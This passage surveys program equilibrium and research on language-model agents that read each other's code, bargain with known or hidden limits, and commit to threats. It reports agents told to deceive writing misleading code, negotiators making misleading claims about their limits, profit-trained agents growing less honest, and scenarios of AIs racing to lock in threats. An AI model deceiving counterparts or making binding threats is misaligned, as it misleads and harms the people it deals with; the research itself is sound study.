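1. Suppose P had a proof. A would find a proof that B cooperates, and B would find a proof that A cooperates.
2. Both programs would then cooperate, because their code tells them to cooperate when they find such a proof. So P would be true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 use only the two programs' code, so the proof system can carry out the same reasoning. It can therefore prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".
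4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
5. Each program's search finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

Step 4 works because a proof system that can do arithmetic can also form sentences that refer to their own provability. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then P is true". If L had a proof, the system could confirm that proof, combine it with L and derive P, so P would have a proof as well. By step 3, P would then be true. This reasoning shows that if L has a proof, then P is true, which is L itself, so the system has now proved L. It can confirm that proof, and P follows.

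The same argument doesn't lead to mutual defection. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that its rival cooperates and defects only if its search fails, so no proof triggers defection. The argument also works when the programs' texts differ, so an extra space in one of them doesn't prevent cooperation.

A search through all possible proofs might never end. Andrew Critch solved this problem in 2019 with a version that considers only proofs up to a fixed length, such as a million characters (Oesterheld, 2022, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*). Two of these programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

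What a program does when its search fails also matters. A more trusting program cooperates unless it can prove that its rival will defect. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open problem by proving that this program cooperates with the original one, which defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns either program into the other, and their proof system treats the two words alike, so the programs must take opposite actions when they meet. Since no rival can exploit the original program, the trusting one must be the one that cooperates, and it gets 0.

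The main practical difficulty is finding the proofs. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the rival is a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what it will output, though running it is much easier.

### Cooperating after a simulation

A program could simply run its rival and copy the result. But if the rival does the same, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by making the program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability ε:

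```
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run other_program against this_program
    copy its action
```

When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a chance ε of stopping the chain. If ε is 10%, a chain contains nine simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one before it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The simulations take the place of earlier rounds.

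The chance of unconditional cooperation must be low, because a rival can exploit it. A rival's average payoff against this program is:

| ε | Rival always cooperates | Rival cooperates half the time | Rival always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 2.43 | 1.40 |
| 33% | 3 | 2.83 | 2.33 |
| 50% | 3 | 3.13 | 3 |

A rival that always defects gains nothing as long as ε is at most 1/2, but one that randomises can do better. At an ε of 1/2, a rival that flips a coin gets 3.13, because it sometimes cooperates in the simulation, which the program copies, and then defects in the real game. With these payoffs, a pair of simulating programs is an equilibrium only if both use an ε of 1/3 or less. Oesterheld's limit is 2/3 because he sets the payoff for defecting on a cooperator at 4 instead of 5.

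Simulation becomes harder with three players. If each program runs both of the others, every simulation can start two more, and when ε is small, new simulations start faster than old ones end. Running only one rival, chosen at random, avoids this but doesn't reveal whom to punish. If player 2 defects in the simulation, it may be cheating or punishing player 3 for cheating.

Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program uses the list to work out which round of an imaginary repeated game it is in. It then simulates the others with the beginning of the list removed, which places them in earlier rounds. A program in the first round acts without simulating the others, so the process always ends. With a shared list, these programs can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than the other players could limit them to. Cooper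 and colleagues also proved that without a shared list, no program that relies on simulation can sustain all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's programs can.

### Which programs get along

People who write programs independently may choose different methods, so it matters whether the methods work together. Oesterheld proved that the proof-searching and simulating programs cooperate with each other. If the proof-searching program cooperates, the simulating one does too, either by copying it or by chance. A proof that the simulating program cooperates would therefore make its own conclusion true, because the proof-searching program would find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem again guarantees that such a proof exists.

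The table shows what the program in each row earns on average against the program in each column, with ε at 10%.

| | Copy-only | Proof | Simulation | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy-only** | 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 5 | 1 |
| **Proof** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Simulation** | 0.9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| **Always cooperates** | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Always defects** | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 5 | 1 |

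The two robust programs cooperate with a program that always cooperates, so they each get 3 when they could get 5 by defecting. Bárász and colleagues also designed a less generous program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its rival will cooperate with it and that the rival would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against unconditional cooperators but still cooperates with the proof-searching program. It also cooperates with the simulating program, if PrudentBot allows for the small chance that a simulating program cooperates with a defector.

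Being readable helps a program that cooperates conditionally, because its rival can see that it would not benefit from defecting, but it can hurt a program that cooperates unconditionally, since the rival can see that defection would go unpunished.

### Almost any outcome can be an equilibrium

The copy-only program can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz's general version contains a plan for every player and a punishment for anyone who submits a different text. If all the texts match, each program carries out its part of the plan. If one player's text differs, the other programs act to keep that player's payoff as low as possible. A player who gets at least as much from the plan as from the punishment has no reason to deviate.

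Tennenholtz proved that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it by choosing their actions independently and no player gets less than the others could hold them down to. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. Results of this kind are called folk theorems because game theorists knew the first ones, about repeated games, before anyone published them.

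Kalai and colleagues removed the independence requirement for two-player games. In one of their examples, each player either fights or gives way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, each gets 0. If the players randomise separately with the same odds, they do best by each fighting with probability 5/8, which gives each an average of 3.125. If they could toss one coin to decide who fights, each would average 5.

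Neither player can trust the other to toss the coin, so Kalai and colleagues have each player submit a number between 0 and 1 along with a plan. The commitment devices add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If the result is below 0.5, the first player fights, and otherwise the second does. As long as one player picks its number at random, the other cannot influence the result. If the two plans differ, both players fall back on punishment. The players may also decline to commit and play the original game.

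This flexibility also allows many equilibria that are bad for at least one player. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. Other equilibria favor one player. Suppose both players submit the same program, which has the second player always cooperate and the first cooperate only 40% of the time, and which defects if the two programs' texts differ. The first player averages 4.2 and the second averages 1.2. The second player accepts this because submitting any other program would earn them at most 1.

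The players therefore face the house buyer's problem again. If one submits the lopsided program and the other submits one that requires both to cooperate, the texts differ, so both defect and get 1. Readable code lets the players keep to a bargain, but they still have to agree on which one. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an earlier version of their paper, that their method needs substantial coordination to achieve anything better than mutual punishment. They suggest a default that players could adopt without further discussion, such as the plan with the highest total payoff. That would help in the prisoner's dilemma, where the highest total is also an even split, but it would help less where the best plans favour different players, since each would prefer a different default.

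### Programs that know only part of the truth

All of these results assume that each program receives the other's exact code. In Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial transparency, a program instead receives a probability for each program it might be facing. These probabilities depend on the program the rival submitted, but they may not identify it. They can range from uninformative, when they are the same whatever the rival submitted, to fully accurate, when they always identify the right program.

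When the proof-searching program is uncertain which rival it faces, it can be given a level of caution. The program adds up the probabilities of the rivals that it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches that level. For example, if there is a 70% chance that the rival provably cooperates and a 30% chance that it always defects, the program cooperates at a caution level of 0.6 and defects at 0.8. Rivals can now exploit the program, because it may cooperate when it is facing the one that always defects.

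Whether transparency helps depends on what a player can change without the other noticing. A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can replace any program it submits with one that looks the same to its rival but takes whatever action the player chooses. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players have undetectable deviations, and neither randomises over which program to submit, the possible outcomes are exactly the original game's Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises. In the prisoner's dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection.

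To prove this, suppose two programs cooperate in equilibrium. One player could replace its program with another that looks identical but defects. The rival's program would receive the same information as before, so it would still cooperate, and the player who switched would get 5 instead of 3, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

The theorem applies even if the players learn a great deal about each other, as long as none of it restricts what they do. Knowing an agent's maker, its model family and most of its code doesn't help a rival if an agent with all those features could still defect. Testing has the same weakness, because a program can behave well on the test inputs the other player sees and cheat on everything else. Tests can deter this only if the program can't distinguish them from the real game.

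Bagwell's follower ignores the report, but the rival here may study error-free reports closely and still learn nothing about what the agent will do.

### How much transparency is enough

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of programs with different amounts of information. The eight programs included ones that always cooperate, always defect, search for proofs or simulate their rival. A program earned 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. Programs played in random pairs, and those that earned more than average became more common.

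With full transparency, the game had three groups of equilibria. Everybody cooperated and got 2 in the first, and everybody defected and got 0 in the second. The third was a mixture in which both players cooperated in 11 of 18 encounters and averaged 1.5. In the simulations, every population reached full cooperation, whatever mix of programs it started with. Full cooperation depended on the proof-searching program, which was the only program that both players chose with a probability of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

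They then varied how much a program learned about its rival. The information was either how similarly two programs behaved or how similar their code was. They measured transparency on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the rival's identity that this information removed.

Cooperation did not increase gradually. At a caution level of 0.8, with information about behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency:

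| Caution level | Transparency needed, behaviour | Transparency needed, code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, apart from a few narrow ranges in which they cycled without settling.

The outcomes of some matches depend on an unsolved question in logic about how long certain proofs must be. The results above assume one answer. Under the other answer, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation at full transparency. High transparency still led to full cooperation when information was partial, but there was no longer a single threshold.

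The thresholds are probably low largely because the simulation uses a fixed list of eight programs. With so few possibilities, a little information reveals a lot about which program the other player is running, and no player can write a ninth that resembles a cooperator but defects. Real players could do this, and similarity of code is an especially poor safeguard because changing a single line can turn a cooperative program into a defector. The existence of a threshold is a more useful finding than its exact position. A small improvement in transparency may change nothing unless it crosses the threshold, in which case it may make full cooperation possible.

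### Can language models read a strategy?

For most of this subject's history, the only experiments were a few tournaments, because few people could write programs that read each other's code and fewer could analyse them. Language models can now do both. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could predict from a program's code what it would do.

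They took 239 strategies that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each one, a model had to predict whether the strategy would cooperate ten times in a row against an opponent that always cooperated. Names like "TitForTat" could give the answer away, so the researchers also tested versions with uninformative class names and versions in which random strings replaced every name. They tested twelve models, including these:

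| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The scores for DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, GPT-4.1 and Qwen come from prompts that asked the models to reason step by step. Such prompts made weaker models much more accurate. Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code, for example, rose from 40.2% to 79.7%. Strategies that involved chance were harder to predict than deterministic ones.

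Accuracy of 88% could be enough to support cooperation. Suppose a program cooperates whenever a model classifies its rival as cooperative, and the model is right 88% of the time about cooperators and defectors alike. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a rival that follows the same rule averages 2.87 against this program, while one that always defects averages 1.48. The students who predicted each other's choices after half an hour of conversation were much worse than the model at spotting defectors. But nobody had written the 239 strategies to mislead a reader, and a player who knew which model would read its code could search for a program that the model misclassified.

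These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can also prove what a program will do. Duclaux and colleagues used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models to write most of their proofs about how programs play against each other. The work took about two months and 159,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The programs they studied were tiny, however, and proofs about a neural network would be far harder.

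### Agents that write programs for each other to read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had language models write the programs. Every agent in these games ran on Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The agents differed only in their instructions:

- **Selfish agents** had to maximise their own score.
- **Cooperative agents** had to maximise their score without deceiving or exploiting their opponent.
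- **Deceptive agents** had to use deception where it helped, for example by writing misleading code.

Each pair of agents played ten stages. At each stage, both agents wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game in which they could read each other's code. Before writing the next program, each agent could read its opponent's last one and see the results so far. The researchers ran every pairing ten times.

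They used the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and pick up red and blue coins. A player earns a point for picking up a coin of their own colour. If they take a coin of the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points.

Selfish and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately, and deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. All three types generally did best against cooperative agents.

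GPT-4o classified the agents' programs. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones that frequently wrote code designed mainly to mislead. One deceptive agent's program for the Coin Game simulated the opponent's reply to each possible move and chose the move with the best result. After the first stage, 90.1% of the programs showed some sign of responding to the opponent's previous program.

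The programs themselves read the opponent's code directly most often in the first stage, and much less often after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards short programs similar to tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's earlier moves. In the Coin Game, which requires planning on a grid, their programs mostly became more complex.

These games are a weak test of program equilibrium because, over ten rounds, a program can reward cooperation and punish defection without reading any code. That is impossible in a single prisoner's dilemma. The agents could also replace their programs after every stage, so no commitment lasted longer than ten rounds.

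Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average scores to simulate which type of agent would spread in a large population. In the Coin Game, selfish agents displaced the other two types. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable, and the result depended on the starting mix. Letting programs read each other's code did not by itself lead to cooperation. A 2020 study by Hutter found the same for agents that learned by trial and error and could see each other's strategies.

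## Language models that bargain when limits are known

The agents in the Coin Game could read each other's entire programs. In a negotiation over price, an agent's reservation price, or limit, can matter more than the rest of its instructions. An agent that bargains for somebody normally has to know this limit to tell when to accept an offer and when to walk away. The other side would like to know it too, to see how far it can push.

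People have already started giving such numbers to AI agents. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a week-long marketplace that Anthropic ran in December 2025. About seventy people told Claude agents what they wanted to trade and at what prices, and the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000.

### What a known limit should be worth

Suppose a seller would accept no less than $1.60 for a kilo of rice, and a buyer would pay up to $2.80, so the surplus is $1.20. If the seller knows the buyer's limit and can make one final offer, it asks for $2.80, or a cent less, and takes almost all of the surplus. Now suppose the seller knows only that the buyer's limit is somewhere between $2.10 and $3.00, with every figure equally likely. A higher price is more likely to lose the sale. The seller's best price is $2.30, which a buyer would accept about 78% of the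 time. This buyer accepts it and keeps $0.50 of the surplus.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) summarizes theories of bargaining in which only one side has private information. In these theories, the informed side generally takes most of the surplus, either by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer or by holding out until the other side gives way. Their rules differ somewhat from those of the experiments below, so they are only an approximate benchmark.

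### Five models that did better without the information

Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested the prediction with five models. Two copies of the same model bargained over cheap goods such as rice, soap or a can of tuna. They had up to six rounds, and in each round both agents sent a message and named a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. If six rounds passed without a deal, both got nothing.

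Each model negotiated 80 times in each of four versions: both agents knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each agent knew only its own. An agent that did not know the other's limit still knew the range it came from. A profitable price always existed, and the agents reached a deal at least 97.5% of the time. The table gives average shares of the surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero.

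| Model | Buyer's share, both know | Buyer's share, only seller knows | Seller's share, both know | Seller's share, only buyer knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 48% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 44% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 46% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 50% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 43% | 64% |

Contrary to the prediction, in every model the side that knew less got more than half of the surplus, and more than it got when both sides knew everything.

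The agents' offers explain much of the result. The next table shows each demand as a share of the surplus, averaged over the five models. A demand above 100% means a price beyond the other side's limit.

| | Opening demand | Final demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer who does not know the seller's limit** | 129% | 64% |
| **Seller who knows both limits** | 82% | 32% |
| **Seller who does not know the buyer's limit** | 146% | 63% |
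| **Buyer who knows both limits** | 80% | 31% |

The uninformed agents conceded more than their informed opponents, but their opening offers were so much more extreme that they still got the better deal. About two-thirds of those offers were beyond the other side's limit, compared with 5–7% when both sides were informed. Opening this way carried little risk, because a refused offer used up only one round. The informed agents opened slightly more modestly and conceded more than when both sides were informed, although they could have answered with an extreme demand of their own or refused to move.

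Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare the uninformed side's ignorance to a commitment, citing Schelling's idea that weakness can strengthen a bargainer. The comparison is loose, because an agent that gives up half of its opening demand was not committed to it, and an opponent that stood firm could probably have got more.

To measure the messages' effect, the researchers had GPT-5.2 play again with prices alone. With messages, buyers who did not know the seller's limit paid less than the midpoint price, by 18% of the surplus. Without messages, this advantage fell to about 10%. The advantage of uninformed sellers fell only from 7% to about 6%. Persuasion therefore accounted for about half of the uninformed buyers' advantage and little of the sellers'.

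The informed agents' claims about their own limits were mostly misleading, so too much honesty does not explain why they lost. Another model rated these claims from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful), and they averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a limit of $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. These claims did not win the informed side a better deal.

### Knowing a limit and using it

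*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents can have information without profiting from it. The agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some versions, an agent received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. When only the seller had such a list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had one.

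The agents' written reasoning showed that they understood the lists, but they then offered what the other side wanted without getting enough in return. Making them state what they would give and ask for before each offer did not make the final agreements more efficient. The first price either side named predicted the final deal much better than the agents' actual preferences did.

A list of priorities differs from a reservation price, however, and the evidence on prices is mixed. Cosentino and colleagues note that a 2024 study by Deng and colleagues found that language models exploited unequal information when they bargained over price alone.

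Private information also gave no consistent advantage in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, where a buyer knew whether demand for a product was high or low and the seller did not. When both sides used models from the same company, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. The experiment had no version in which the seller also knew the demand, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the buyer's private information.

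Training can teach a model to use a known limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also studied Qwen3-8B, an older and slightly smaller model than the Qwen in the table. Before further training, its sellers did better than its buyers whichever side was informed, so it did not show the reversal. The researchers then trained copies of it with rewards based only on profit.

In completed deals, the copies trained as buyers took 65% to 74% of the surplus when they knew the seller's limit, and 43% to 53% when they did not. A seller facing one of these buyers would have good reason to keep its limit private. Training also made the agents' claims less honest, although the reward did not encourage deception.

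Keeping the limit secret helped buyers less against one of the trained sellers. That seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's limit in all four versions, whether or not it knew the limit, so its deals lost buyers money on average. It also closed far fewer deals than the untrained model. The buyers were untrained copies that accepted prices they should have refused, so a firm rule against bad deals would have helped them more than secrecy.

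### The price of one sentence

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured how much an agent loses by disclosing its limit to an opponent designed to exploit the disclosure. In this benchmark, the agent negotiates for a person over matters such as a refund, a medical bill or the sale of a used item. The scripted opponent makes an opening offer, then closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its offer and its own limit each time the agent refuses. It accepts any proposal within that limit. But if the agent states its limit, the opponent offers exactly that amount and makes no further concessions.

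Liu scores a deal at the agent's limit as 0 and the best deal that a faithful agent could have reached as 1. A carefully scripted agent averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence stating the agent's limit and left its strategy unchanged, the average fell to 0.00. Every deal the agent made was exactly at the limit, and it closed deals in 60% of cases, down from 82%.

Liu then ran two real models with and without such a sentence in their first message. Only the opponent could see the added sentence. In the first two rows, failed negotiations count as zero surplus, and scores below 0 mean that some deals were worse than the limit.

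| | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| **Average surplus, normal run** | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| **Average surplus with the sentence added** | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| **Change in share of negotiations ending in a deal** | −18 points | −11 points |
| **Change in surplus, undisclosed deals only** | −0.30 | −0.32 |

The last row covers cases where both runs ended in a deal and the model had not revealed its limit in the normal run. It gives the better estimate of how much the models lost because of the sentence, since up to 42% of normal runs already contained a disclosure. The models lost less than the scripted agent mainly because they bargained worse to begin with, and an agent that would otherwise get close to the best available terms has the most to lose by naming its limit.

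Many models reveal their limits without such an intervention. Across 17 open-weight models, the share of negotiations in which the agent stated its limit ranged from 2% to 80%. All but one stated the limit more often than they broke it. Disclosure was only about one percentage point higher when the opponent asked for private information, sometimes the limit itself, than when the opponent was cooperative.

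In one case, an internet provider offered a customer a $140 credit. The customer's agent, running on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, said she would settle for $165 but would file a formal complaint if she got less than $145. The provider paid $145.

Giving Qwen3.5-9B stricter instructions, in a long prompt about protecting private information, reduced the share of negotiations with any kind of leak from 54% to 35%. It also reduced the share that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%.

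Liu acknowledges that this opponent is harsher than today's language models, which often fail to exploit a known limit. The fall from 0.70 to 0 is therefore a worst case, not the usual result of telling another model a limit. But a company could build such an opponent without any advance in AI, by adding the rule "if they state a limit, offer exactly that" to a simple program.

### Who makes the last offer

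In the bargaining part of their experiment, Erdogan and colleagues had ten models play both buyers and sellers, exchanging two, four or six messages. The last message could only accept or reject, so the side that started also had the last chance to make an offer. In one version, the agents learned only whether a profitable price existed, while in another they learned both sides' limits.

With two messages, the first side makes a single final offer, as in the theory, and GPT-5.1 behaved much as the theory predicts. The table gives the seller's average share of the surplus when two copies of GPT-5.1 reached a deal.

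| | Two messages, limits hidden | Two messages, limits known | Six messages, limits known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller starts** | 68.8% | 97.3% | 74.5% |
| **Seller responds** | 27.4% | 0.4% | 32.6% |

Knowing the limits helps the side that makes the final offer but barely helps the side that can only accept or refuse. Erdogan and colleagues found the same when only the seller learned both limits. In two-message games that the seller started, this knowledge raised the seller's average gain in all ten models, compared with games in which both sides knew only that a profitable price existed. When the buyer started, the seller's gain stayed the same or fell in nine of the ten. The comparison is imperfect because buyers facing the informed seller did not know whether a profitable price existed.

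Longer negotiations made the split more even for several models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, but not for Grok 4.7. With six messages and known limits, Grok 4.7's sellers took 98.7% of the surplus when they started and 17.4% when they responded. GPT-5.1 also seemed to make some use of the deadline. When the limits were known, 57% of its six-message negotiations reached the last possible offer, compared with 17% when they were hidden. In about three-quarters of those last offers, it demanded more than it had before.

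Disclosing both limits also makes agents less likely to miss a profitable deal. With four messages, disclosure raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93%, but the agreements became much more lopsided. When the surplus was small, six pairings of different models all scored better with known limits on a measure that rewards both agreement and an even split. When the two limits are close together, a bargainer may reasonably worry more about missing the deal than about getting a poor share of it.

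In a sealed auction with three buyers and three sellers, full disclosure instead caused profitable trades to fail. Each agent named one price and could not change it, like the bargainers whose final offers cross in the post. When all the agents knew one another's limits, buyers generally offered less and sellers asked for more, so their prices were often incompatible. Claude Opus 5.5's agents achieved 64% of the possible gains, compared with 95% when they knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked.

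When only one side of the auction learned the exact figures, that side's share of the gains rose in all four models that Erdogan and colleagues tested. This is consistent with the offers in *Used Car Salesbots?*, where the informed agents conceded their advantage over several rounds. A sealed auction has no later rounds for them to do this.

### Limits that show without being stated

An agent's offers can reveal its limit even if it never states it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of an agent that offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950 for health insurance. The shrinking increases suggest a budget of about $3,000.

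Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000, and trained three kinds of prediction program to estimate the budget from the offers. The programs came within about $300 in 82–83% of cases, compared with about 10% for always guessing the middle of the range. Adding random variation to the offers, mostly in the early rounds, reduced the programs' accuracy to 33–40%, but the share of successful negotiations also fell from 97% to 90%.

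The first set of figures probably overstates the danger, because Rani's agents followed a fixed formula that took them to their budget by the last round, and the prediction programs could see the whole negotiation, including the final price. The programs had learned from agents that did not vary their offers, so an opponent with experience of the new agents might do better than 40%. Even so, an agent should avoid conceding on a predictable path that ends at its limit.

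Both sides can also disclose their limits and preferences to a neutral party instead of to each other. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), a language model interviewed each side in confidence after they reached an initial agreement, then proposed improvements. It rarely changed the price and instead added other terms that people's own agreements almost never contained.

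Erdogan and colleagues tested a mediator in a game where two agents exchanged goods that they valued differently. When the mediator knew exactly what each good was worth to each agent, its proposals came close to the largest possible total gain. When the agents had this information and negotiated directly, they did worse than when each knew only how the other ranked the goods. The mediator used the information to maximise the total gain, as instructed, while each agent used it to pursue its own gain.

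### A limit is not a demand

How much an agent loses by disclosing its limit depends on how well the other side can exploit it. The five models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested mostly didn't exploit it, but Liu's scripted opponent, the trained buyers and GPT-5.1 with a single final offer all did. Someone who sends an agent to negotiate will seldom know which kind of opponent it will meet, so the agent should normally keep its limit private, unless the surplus is likely to be so small that finding a deal matters more than getting a larger share.

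This is consistent with the case of the house buyer, who gained by showing the seller a signed contract. In the rice example, an agent that admits it could pay $2.80 tells the seller that any price up to $2.80 is acceptable and gives the seller no reason to settle for less. But if the buyer's principal had made it impossible for the agent to pay more than $2.00, and the seller could verify this, the restriction would work like the house buyer's bet and leave the buyer with $0.80 of the surplus. The agent that wanted a $165 credit was not bound to its demand, and revealed in the same sentence that it would accept $145.

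No agent in these experiments could prove a commitment of this kind. The nearest equivalent is in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, where each agent's prompt stated how patient both sides were. The experiment's design could explain some of the variation in how the agents split the surplus, and these figures accounted for 90% of that part. A principal can choose its agent's figure regardless of how patient it really is, much as the firm's owner could choose a manager's bonus. The best figure depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling, so announcing great patience was not always best.

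## Threats against an agent whose values are known

A negotiator that reveals its limit may get a poor price, but it can still refuse the deal and be no worse off than before. Someone who knows what an agent values can also threaten to destroy those things, and refusing the demand does not protect the agent from that loss.

Suppose a target owns something worth 10. A threatener demands 4 and says that it will otherwise destroy the thing, which would cost the threatener 1. The threat is empty without a commitment, because a threatener that has met with a refusal would rather save the 1. But suppose the threatener can run a program that carries out the threat automatically unless the target pays, and the target can run a program that never pays. The payoffs are as follows, with the target's first:

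| | Threatener commits | Threatener does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Target would pay** | 6, 4 | 10, 0 |
| **Target never pays** | 0, −1 | 10, 0 |

If the threatener reads that the target would pay, it commits to the threat and collects 4. If it reads that the target has a fixed policy of never paying, it leaves the target alone, because it would lose 1 and gain nothing by threatening. If both commit before seeing each other's commitments, the threatener destroys everything the target has and loses 1 itself.

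The never-pay policy helps only if the threatener can read it. A threatener that cannot tell which targets would pay gains from threatening all of them if more than a fifth would. A target that refuses then gets 0, while one that pays keeps 6. If fewer than a fifth would pay, the threatener threatens nobody, and those who would have paid keep 10. Being readable therefore helps targets that refuse and harms targets that pay.

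### The race to commit first

Each side gains 4 by committing before the other. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this incentive can push agents to commit as early as possible, before they have thought carefully or learned about each other. The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. Such an agent threatens anyone who seems likely to give in, and gives in to credible threats. Which commitment counts as first depends on what each agent knows, because an agent gives way to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses.

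Suppose the target can check whether the threatener has committed, but the threatener will have committed by the time the check finishes. A target that checks first will find a committed threatener, pay, and keep 6. A target that adopts the never-pay policy without checking gets 10 if the threatener has not yet committed and 0 if it has. Not checking is better if the chance that the threatener has already committed is below 40%. A threatener that expects to lose its opportunity by waiting should commit without checking if the chance that the target already refuses all threats is below 80%. If each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other has already committed, both commit, and the target loses the thing worth 10.

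The danger comes from the delay in checking. If checking took no time, the target could always check first. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, describes a similar case in a 2026 research agenda. Two AIs each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done.

Early commitments may also be badly designed. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial general intelligences that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One objects to demands above the Nash bargaining solution, the other to demands above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war.

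These two standards can conflict. Suppose two systems are dividing 10 units of computing power, and the second cannot use more than 5. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, so each gets 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first gets 6.67 and the second 3.33. If the first system asks for 6.67 and the second punishes any demand above the Nash share, they fight, although each is following a recognised standard of fairness.

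Kokotajlo argues that even a highly capable AI might not see the danger coming, because the incentive to commit early may take effect before the AI is wise enough in the relevant ways. Kokotajlo also argues that threats and costly fights could be more common among AIs than among people, where they are fairly rare, because an AI could bind itself just by changing its code and might be less restrained by concern for its reputation. A friend of Kokotajlo's, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she had no way to make the threat binding.

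Kokotajlo described these claims as weakly held, but added in 2020 that the problem was among the most important to think about. A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that a superintelligence could escape the other side's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

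In the extortion game, declining to look protects the target from being influenced, but both sides can still commit. Nobody has observed this kind of race between AIs, so the disagreement is largely about how quickly future systems could commit and how quickly others could check those commitments. Kokotajlo's concern is most convincing where systems can commit quickly and others are slow to check.

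### Refusing every threat

A never-pay policy gives the target its best result if the threatener reads it in time. The policy has to be a real commitment, because a target that has already received a binding threat would rather pay and keep 6. It deters only threateners who would lose by carrying out the threat. A competitor that would gain from destroying the target's property might do so regardless of the target's policy.

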